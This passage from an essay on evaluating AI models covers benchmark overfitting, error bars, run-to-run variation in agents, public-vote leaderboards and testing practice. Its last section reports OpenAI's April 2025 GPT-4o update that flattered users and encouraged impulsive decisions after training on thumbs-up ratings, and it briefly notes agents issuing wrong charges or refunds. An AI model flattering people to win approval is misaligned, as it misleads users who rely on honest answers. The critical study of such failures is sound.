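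The best evidence comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They built a new ImageNet test set using 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and the original labelling instructions. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the original, but their ranking barely changed.

As before, R̂ is a model's error rate on the test items and R its error rate on the population they came from. R̂′ and R′ are the same rates for the new set. The increase in errors has three possible sources:

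R̂′ − R̂ = (R − R̂) + (R′ − R) + (R̂′ − R′)

The term R − R̂ is the effect of fitting models to the old test images, R′ − R is the difference between the two populations, and R̂′ − R′ is sampling error, which is only about one point with 10,000 images. Newer models lost slightly less than older ones, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If fitting to the test were the main cause, the newer models should have lost the most, because researchers had spent more years tuning against the same images. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, scores returned almost exactly to their original levels.

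The stable ranking of models strongly supports using ImageNet to compare them. But the top model's error rate rose from 17% to 28% on new images chosen to be as similar as possible to the old ones. Someone who had planned for the original error rate could not have predicted this increase from the ranking.

Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as safe, since a worse model may rank higher if it has "crammed better for the test". He proposes training every model on the same material for the task before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports him. Models ranked differently on GSM8K and on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, but the two rankings became much more alike after each model had been prepared for the task. Comparing prepared models helps a researcher who wants to know which has more potential,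 but a customer who buys a model as it is needs to know how it performs without that preparation.

Other recent evidence is mixed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All of the top 30 agents changed rank, and the leader dropped to fifth. When Cognition replaced FrontierCode 1.1 with the harder version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra kept the top two places out of six, but SWE-2 fell from third to last. Its score went from 50.0% to 23.9%, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 53.3% to 42.8%. Buyers comparing these two models on the old version would have seen a gap of 3.3 points, but on the harder version it was 18.9.

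### When a high score does carry over

The CORE-Bench study had more encouraging results. Nadgir and colleagues corrected the faulty tasks, removed the shortcuts and added some new tasks, which brought the main set to 39. They also prepared a separate set of 19 similar tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, which the original benchmark did not cover. Twelve versions of OpenAI's Codex agent averaged 94% on the main set, with scores from 85% to 97%, and 91% on the set of 19, with scores from 84% to 100%.

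Here the models' scores carried over to the new fields better than their ranking did. GPT-5.1 had the second-lowest score on the main set and GPT-5.3-Codex tied for the highest, yet GPT-5.1 outscored GPT-5.3-Codex in the new fields. With 19 tasks, each is worth about five points, so neither ranking means much.

The result is evidence against the view that near-perfect scores are usually an artefact of the test. It does not guarantee that agents will do as well on other work, because all the tasks use code that somebody had already confirmed would run. The team also dropped five tasks from the new set after examining the agents' failures. That was reasonable if the tasks were broken, but it tends to raise scores, because faults in the tasks that agents passed are less likely to be noticed. The 95% confidence interval for a perfect score on 19 tasks runs from 83% to 100%, so an agent that passed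 all of them might still fail about one time in six.

The ranking is therefore most useful for drawing up a shortlist, provided that the models' scores are far apart and the testers blocked obvious ways of finding the answers. It cannot show whether the best model is good enough. Two models that fail on 2% and 4% of customers' questions are ranked in the same order as two that fail on 20% and 40%, but perhaps only the first two would be reliable enough for the heating firm. The firm also could not rely on the model to point out its own failures. When Nadgir and colleagues asked five of the Codex agents how confident they were, their average confidence was 32%, although they had succeeded 93% of the time. None of the five seemed to do better than random guessing at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

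## How results change with the prompt, the harness and the run

Even if a benchmark has sound questions, a correct answer key and no leaks, a model's score on it will change if the testers pick other questions, run the model again, reword the prompt or swap the harness. The effect of picking other questions is the easiest to calculate.

### The error bar on a score

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between that score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If the model gets a share p of n items right, and the items are independent,

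SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Say the heating firm's manager writes 30 test questions and the model answers 24 of them correctly, which is 80%. Then

SE = √(0.8 × 0.2/30) ≈ 0.073

or about 7 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here from about 66% to 94%. The model might fail on a third of such questions or on one in seventeen. To halve that interval, the manager would need 120 questions.

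Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same text, so the questions are not independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For one of Anthropic's models, the standard error was 0.44 points under the ordinary formula and 1.34 points after accounting for shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true margins of error are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

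The standard error formula is unreliable on small tests. If a model gets all 30 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the model is certain to be perfect. By the rule of three, it might still fail as often as one time in ten. If the model gets 29 right, the confidence interval extends to 103%, which is impossible.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how well confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which assume a large sample, work on small tests. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 items for models whose true accuracy they had set, and counted how often the "95%" interval contained that accuracy. It did so 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller tests. They call this "fairly catastrophic", which seems strong for 100 items, where the interval misses about one time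 in 13 instead of one in 20.

The recommended replacements are the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, each of which takes a line or two of code. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, with the standard error calculated separately for each accuracy. For 24 right out of 30 it runs from 63% to 90%, and for 30 out of 30 from 89% to 100%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, then updates on the results. When questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave the right coverage at every test size.

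Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual formula works well enough when its assumptions hold, but they argue that nobody can say in advance how many test items are enough, and that the alternatives do no worse on large tests. The Bayesian method can be criticised because its results depend on the starting assumption. The true accuracies in the main simulations followed that assumption, which favours the method, but it still generally matched or beat the usual formula when the researchers drew the accuracies from other distributions.

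### Comparing two models on the same questions

A buyer usually wants to know whether one model is better than another. If both have answered the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each question instead of comparing their average scores.

Imagine that model A gets 170 of 200 questions right (85%) and model B 160 (80%). If the manager treats these as separate tests, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, so the five-point gap could easily be chance. But suppose the models agree on 180 questions, A alone is right on 15 and B alone on 5. The standard error of the average difference is then

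√((20/200 − 0.05²)/200) ≈ 0.022

and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points. Pairing helps because both models find many of the same questions easy or hard, and that shared difficulty cancels out.

Rankings of many models need more caution, because each extra comparison is another chance of a fluke. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU. Nine models make 36 pairs, and among 36 comparisons of equally good models, one or two would look significant by luck, so Chandrahas applied a stricter standard. Under that standard, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, even with 14,042 questions. Those gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant if tested alone. A paired analysis might have found some of them significant, but it needs each model's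 individual answers, and only average scores were public.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

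This randomness adds to the error in a score. Miller splits the variance of an average score over n questions, with K answers to each, into two parts:

Var(score) = (V + S/K)/n

V is the variation in difficulty between questions, and S is the average variation between repeated answers to the same question. Asking each question more times reduces only the part of the total variance that comes from S. If difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but more repeats can never reduce it by more than two-thirds.

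Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce variation between runs, because doing so changes the behaviour that the tester set out to measure. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from one-third to 100% across the questions in a true-or-false test, its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, which is right on 75% of the questions. A customer whose product runs at the normal temperature will still see 67%.

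Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers either. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a graphics chip repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times and gave the same result every time, down to the last digit. This counts against a common explanation for the differing answers, that graphics chips do many sums at once and finish them in an unpredictable order.

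According to the post quoted by Willison (2025), the main cause is the changing load on the provider's servers. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the server groups the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips can also change answers, most of all in models that reason at length before answering.

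Agents have further sources of variation. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran three agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, at temperature zero and with software that removes the effect of batch size. The agents still solved some tasks in one run and failed them in another. The first agent solved 29.3% of tasks in one run but only 16.6% in all of three runs. The share fell from 25.9% to 18.0% for the second agent and from 29.0% to 20.5% for the third. The desktop is a likely cause, since a window that opens a moment later gives the agent a different screenshot.

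### Clearer wording and a better harness

Typing errors can lower a model's score, as they did for GPT-5.4 on school mathematics. Vague instructions can also lower it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues noticed that OSWorld's instructions often allow several readings, but the grader accepts only one. They rewrote the instructions to state what the grader checks, without explaining how to do the task.

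A separate experiment kept the original instructions but changed the harness so that an agent that failed could try again up to five times. In one version, the harness only notified the agent that it had failed. In the other, a language model played the user and explained what was wrong. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Agent | Original test | Clearer instructions | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with an explanation |
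|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

GPT-5 led Kimi by almost seven points in the original test, but the two were nearly level when they could retry with an explanation. All three agents could do better than their original scores suggested, Kimi by more than 20 points.

However, the higher figures depend on a good deal of help. The simulated user drew on the grader's signals, which showed when the agent had failed. A real customer may not notice that a spreadsheet is wrong, or may never have decided which interpretation of their request they meant.

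### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose one agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another has an 80% chance of success each time it attempts any task. A benchmark that runs each task once will give both a score of about 80%.

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts at a task, averaged over all tasks, and pass^k is the average chance that it succeeds in all k. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p, these chances are 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ.

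| Agent | Single run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | nearly 100% | about 33% |

An agent that averages 80% can have a pass^5 (the chance that it succeeds in all five runs of a task) anywhere from 33% to 80%. A single run per task can't show where in that range it falls.

Which of the two agents is more useful depends on whether someone can tell a good result from a bad one. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can run the second agent until the tests pass, and will almost always get a working program. The first agent is much more useful to a heating firm that sends replies straight to customers, because the firm can learn which requests the agent gets wrong and send those to an engineer.

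Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a strong agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but every time on only about 36%, so on roughly four tasks in ten it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

### Running the same test again

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, did the same with Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed an average of 19.3% of the tasks per run. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 on all five attempts, which gives a pass^5 of 13.8%.

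They then ran each of five agents five times on 50 of those tasks and sorted each result into pass, partial or fail. The share of tasks whose category changed between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Sonnet 4.6. A low share can reflect consistent failure, because a task that an agent fails every time also counts as stable.

These figures also vary between sets of runs. In the first set, Sonnet changed bands on 25% of the 87 tasks. At that rate, it would have changed bands on about 13 of the 50 tasks chosen at random for the second set, but it did so on 23. Five runs are enough to show that an agent is inconsistent, but evidently too few to rank agents by their inconsistency.

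More recent models show the same problem. Sediqin and colleagues also analysed public runs of five agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks. Of the 180 passes, 68 did not hold across five runs, including 21 of 43 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 13 of 47 for Claude Opus 5.5. Submitters chose their own harness and settings, so the models can be compared only loosely.

On both benchmarks, tasks recorded as passes tended to score lower when repeated. Chance alone would produce this, since a task with even odds that happened to pass the first time can only pass again or fail. On Agents' Last Exam, recorded failures tended to improve by about as much, so the overall average hardly changed. A benchmark's average score can therefore be stable even though many of its individual results would change on a repeat run. Averages can vary too. Sediqin and colleagues cite a study of 60,000 agent runs on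 SWE-bench Verified in which single-run scores varied by up to 6 points.

Repetition also matters in safety tests, which often take one answer per prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave four models about 225 risky prompts and compared the results from three answers per prompt with those from up to 100. With three answers at temperature zero, 82% of model-prompt pairs showed no failure. More sampling revealed intermittent failures, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 answers. Some models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

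Broadwater's conclusion that testing with few samples per prompt systematically underestimates the risk holds for the number of prompts that can ever go wrong, but it shouldn't hold for the average failure rate. Three answers per prompt give a noisier estimate of that average than 100 do, but not a biased one, so a tester who wants only the average should test more prompts with fewer answers each. The four models tested, which included GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, are too old or too small for the results to show how often current models fail.

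### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), is the most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They found four concerns that recur in how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and turned these into twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What a high value means |
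|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | A task ends the same way on every run |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | The agent uses the same kinds of action on every run |
| Consistency | Order of actions | It takes them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and computing vary little |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when a tool fails or times out |
| Robustness | Environment | It holds up when data arrive in another format |
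| Robustness | Prompt | It holds up when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Stated confidence is close to the actual result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | The agent rarely breaks a rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | The breaches that do occur are minor |

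Outcome consistency is the simplest to work through. Run each of T tasks K times, let p̂ₜ be the share of successes on task t, and compute

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1 to the score, and one that succeeds half the time contributes 0. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks therefore scores 1, while an agent with an 80% chance on every task scores 0.36 if its success rates are known exactly. With five runs per task, as in this study, chance raises the second agent's score to about 0.49 on average, and an agent with a 50% chance on every task would score about 0.2 instead of 0.

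The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out and report it separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would have a reassuring average.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26.

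Each agent ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also gave each agent five rewordings of each request, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the names and formats of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The separate metrics moved unevenly:

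- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common breach was a wrong charge or refund.
- Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely from run to run.
- Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent can be right about its overall success rate without knowing which of its answers are wrong.
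- Most models coped well with failing tools and altered data formats. Rewording the request caused more trouble, with large differences between models and modest progress in the latest ones.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more. But the formula also counts a model as consistent when it fails a task every time, so a weak model can get a high consistency score.

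They also compared results on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks with results on the full 50. Calibration looked much worse on the full set, because an agent that had solved a task and said so appeared overconfident when the answer key was wrong. Consistency and robustness were not reliably better on the sound tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues concede that two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, that they used a single harness for each, and that the model judging safety can make mistakes. They also say that the choice of metrics and the way of averaging them are subjective. Running agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone is about 8 points at 80% accuracy, so small trends on that benchmark deserve little weight.

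They answer two objections. The first is that reliability needs no separate measurement, because a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it and will stay far from it as researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. This is a good reason to use the metrics in research, but a weaker one for a business, whose work doesn't get harder when the benchmarks do. If an agent's accuracy on the heating firm's requests rose from 80% to 99%, its pass^5 would have to be at least 95%, whatever the pattern of its failures. The separate metrics are most useful to the firm when accuracy is middling.

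The other objection is that reliability in this sense isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is a poor one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and say users can give such metrics less weight or drop them.

### Why more tasks may not steady a ranking

If scores are noisy, the obvious answer is a bigger benchmark. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show where that stops working. They analysed nearly 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. Despite the title, they measure how stable a ranking is, and not how dependable the agents are. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the differences between models that would persist with other tasks and other harnesses. For a benchmark with n tasks and h harnesses, it is

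stability = M / (M + T/n + H/h + E/(nh))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T reflects how far models' strengths differ from task to task, H reflects how far some models suit some harnesses better than others, and E is the remaining variance. As the number of tasks, n, grows, the terms with T and E shrink towards zero, but H/h stays the same because h is the number of harnesses. If M and H are equal and the benchmark uses two harnesses, stability cannot exceed two-thirds, however many tasks there are.

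Adding unlimited similar tasks would raise stability by at most 0.097 on the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, stability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. The way to raise it there is to test the same models in more harnesses.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the rankings from two harnesses would agree on the same models and tasks. Their measure of agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, partly because most of these benchmarks offered only two or three harnesses to compare. Changing the harness often altered which tasks a model solved but had little effect on its total.

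For ranking models across many kinds of work, varying the tasks helps more than adding more of them. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, rather than using just one, raised the projected stability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced selection costing about $19,000 would rank the models about as well. A balanced selection is less useful to a firm with only one kind of work, which needs many tasks of that kind.

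Such a firm does have one advantage, because it buys a finished product with the model and harness already combined, and the rankings of fixed combinations were very stable, at 0.935 to 0.994. This advantage applies only if the product uses the same harness as the test, and only to the rankings, because the scores were substantially less stable on all nine benchmarks.

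## What informal testing shows and misses

The heating firm's manager may distrust benchmark scores and prefer to try the model. Many people do the same, or rely on public votes comparing models, or trust that the developer tried the product thoroughly before releasing it.

### Trying a model by hand

Suppose the manager types in a dozen questions and gets a dozen good answers. Even if the manager had drawn the questions at random from the firm's calls, a model that fails on one call in five would pass all twelve about 7% of the time. In practice the manager makes up the questions, which will tend to be ones the manager can answer, worded as an engineer would word them. A customer may write only that the boiler is making that noise again.

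Demonstrations on social media are an even worse sample. Mehta (2026) complains in *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark* that the same five demonstrations had filled the author's feed within an hour of OpenAI releasing GPT-6 Astra, including a copy of Minecraft made from one prompt and a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. A developer can easily prepare a model for five famous prompts. People also share successes more readily than failures. If 1,000 people try a prompt that works 20% of the time, about 200 will succeed and 800 will fail. If half of those who succeed post the result, but only 5% of those who fail do, readers will see about 100 successes and 40 failures, and may conclude that the prompt works 71% of the time.

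### What people infer from a few answers

Informal testing also depends on what the tester concludes from the results. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict, and people changed their estimates more often after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

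Vafa and colleagues explain the danger with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who tries the second model may reasonably conclude that it can do all mathematics, and will then make more errors with it than with the first, even though the second model is at least as good on every question.

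They also report that this happens with real models. Of the eight they compared, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for users who would rely on a model when they were 50% sure of it, but worst for cautious users who wanted to be 99% sure. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the score at the 99% setting depends almost entirely on how much people doubt that a model can answer the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392, so people would have given either model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The score also doesn't account for GPT-4 getting fewer questions wrong. The participants judged unnamed models, so nobody in the study formed an opinion of GPT-4 by using it.

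Other experiments found that people overgeneralise in both directions. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people assume the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for an AI, so they may give up on a useful tool after it fails at something people find easy.

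Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did not see that reaction. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure and 21 cents after five. Failures on the simplest diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on the most complex ones. Participants seem to have learned too little from what they saw, since the ten attempts, taken at face value, implied that the tool was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. However, they had to write their own prompts, which may partly explain why they bid less than this.

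### Do models still fail at easy things?

If models failed only on hard tasks, a few successes on easy ones would help identify a range of difficulty in which they were reliable. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for such a range in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They tested the models on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and changes to short texts, and placed these tasks on a scale of how hard people expected them to be.

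Newer models got more answers right, but GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items. The researchers found almost no level of difficulty at which errors were rare. The main exception was GPT-4 on the easier science questions. When earlier models failed, they often produced nothing that counted as an answer, whereas later ones gave a plausible wrong answer. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. They caught enough of the errors only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify.

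These models date from 2020 to 2023, and none reasoned at length before answering. In late 2024 Zhou and colleagues collected examples of the same faults in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, but examples alone cannot show how common the faults were.

On school mathematics, the best models have since closed most of the gap. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, for which it had the error rates of real candidates. Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% right at its high reasoning setting, missing only two problems, but 37% at its low setting. GPT-5.1 got 93% with reasoning and 9% without, so two people who tried it by hand in different modes would have formed opposite opinions of it. On the 204 easier problems, extra reasoning also turned between 2% and 5% of the answers of three open-weight models from right to wrong.

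Leading models of mid-2026 still failed at some tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96%, while GPT-5.5 solved 11% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Someone who had spent an afternoon asking Claude Fable 5 to write code would not have guessed these scores. Both models have since had successors, and a test of one weakness cannot show how many others there are.

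Users may also meet weak spots more often than a tester does. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains this with the inspection paradox, which is why people who arrive at a bus stop at random tend to do so during the longer gaps between buses. A model's knowledge can be pictured as points scattered along a line, with errors most likely in the wide gaps. If one gap is nine times as wide as another, nine-tenths of the tasks that land in either will land in the wider one, but a tester who tries one question in each will give them equal weight.

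### Letting the public vote

One person's dozen questions are a tiny sample, but a website can collect millions of questions. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, anyone can type in a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. New prompts come in every day from people who want an answer, so the site avoids some of the problems of a fixed list of questions.

The operators turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used for sports. Each model gets a score, and if model A has score a and model B has score b,

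P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

If model A leads model B by 100 points, A should win 64% of the votes between them. The software looks for the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models that were never paired in a vote. This works only if the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs.

A vote records which answer somebody preferred, and voters may not know, or check, which one is right. Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in other ways of evaluating models, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It blames voters' preference for long, confident, well-formatted answers. Choosing between two answers at random would produce about the same rate of disagreement, so readers would need to know more about how the company chose and judged the votes before relying on the figure.

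The case of Llama 4 Maverick is better evidence that style matters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version it had tuned to please voters, different from the one it released for download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the operators said Meta should have made this clearer and promised to add the public version and change their rules.

### Choosing the best of many variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. Meta tested at least 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the site.

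Choosing the best score exaggerates quality even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters ten identical models. Each gets its true score plus some random noise from the particular votes it happens to receive. If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance that all ten scores fall below a level z, measured in standard deviations above the true score, is

P(best < z) = Φ(z)¹⁰

where Φ(z) is the chance that a single score falls below z. The best score is as likely to be above z as below it when Φ(z)¹⁰ = 0.5. That gives Φ(z) ≈ 0.933 and z ≈ 1.5. The average of the best score is almost the same, at 1.54 standard deviations above the truth. With 27 versions it is about 2.

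Singh, Nan and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard deviation of about 11, so the best of ten copies would have gained roughly 16 points by chance.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two scores differ by no more than the expected noise. That is true, but a company that publishes the higher score still benefits from the noise. LMArena's better argument is that the noise shrinks as votes accumulate. It estimates that the best of 50 identical versions gains only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain fades as the published model collects new votes. LMArena also rejects a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* in which private testing added far more. The simulation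 is hard to defend because the paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for twenty. The size of the gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed.

Real differences between versions do not shrink with more votes. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, though the company considered them about equally good. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical reply, calls this harmless because a benchmark ought to help a developer find its best model. That is reasonable if voters reward what users need, but if they reward bullet points and flattery, a company that tests 27 versions will find the one with the most of both, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Willison was disappointed that the operators' first reply did not address this incentive.

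Developers can also learn what voters like from the prompts Arena sends to their models. Singh, Nan and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, it won 50% of its comparisons on a related benchmark, up from 24% when the mixture had no Arena data. LMArena replies that this benchmark uses only 500 fixed prompts and is judged by a language model, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

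The operators still allow private testing, which they say has been open to every developer under a policy public since March 2024. But if a developer has tested more than ten versions at once, the operators have agreed to mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. Fraud is a separate risk. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates from a simulation that about a thousand votes could change the ranking if there were no defences.

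Most of this dispute matters little to the heating firm. A gain of 16 points means winning 52% of votes instead of 50%, which may decide which model ranks first, but a customer would hardly notice the difference. The bigger problem for the firm is that if two models both give dangerous advice about a gas leak, one of them still wins the vote, and its score doesn't show that both were wrong.

### How a flattering model passed its trials

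Companies can test models in-house far more carefully than a casual voter does. OpenAI did so in April 2025 and still released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update went through. The company ran sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, as well as safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of everyone else. Finally, experienced staff spent time talking to the model, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check".

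Results on the test questions were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while, but its release checks did not test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to release the update.

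The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped make it more agreeable. The A/B test then measured, among other things, whether users gave the model a thumbs-up, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

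Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even small updates. Willison thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks.

In hindsight, the testers were right to be uneasy about the update, but OpenAI does not report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt that way about every second release, their unease was weak evidence of a problem, and a company that always acted on it would release very little. If they rarely felt uneasy, OpenAI should have stopped to find out what was wrong. One case in which their intuition was right is not enough to tell which was true.

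### Private benchmarks in public announcements

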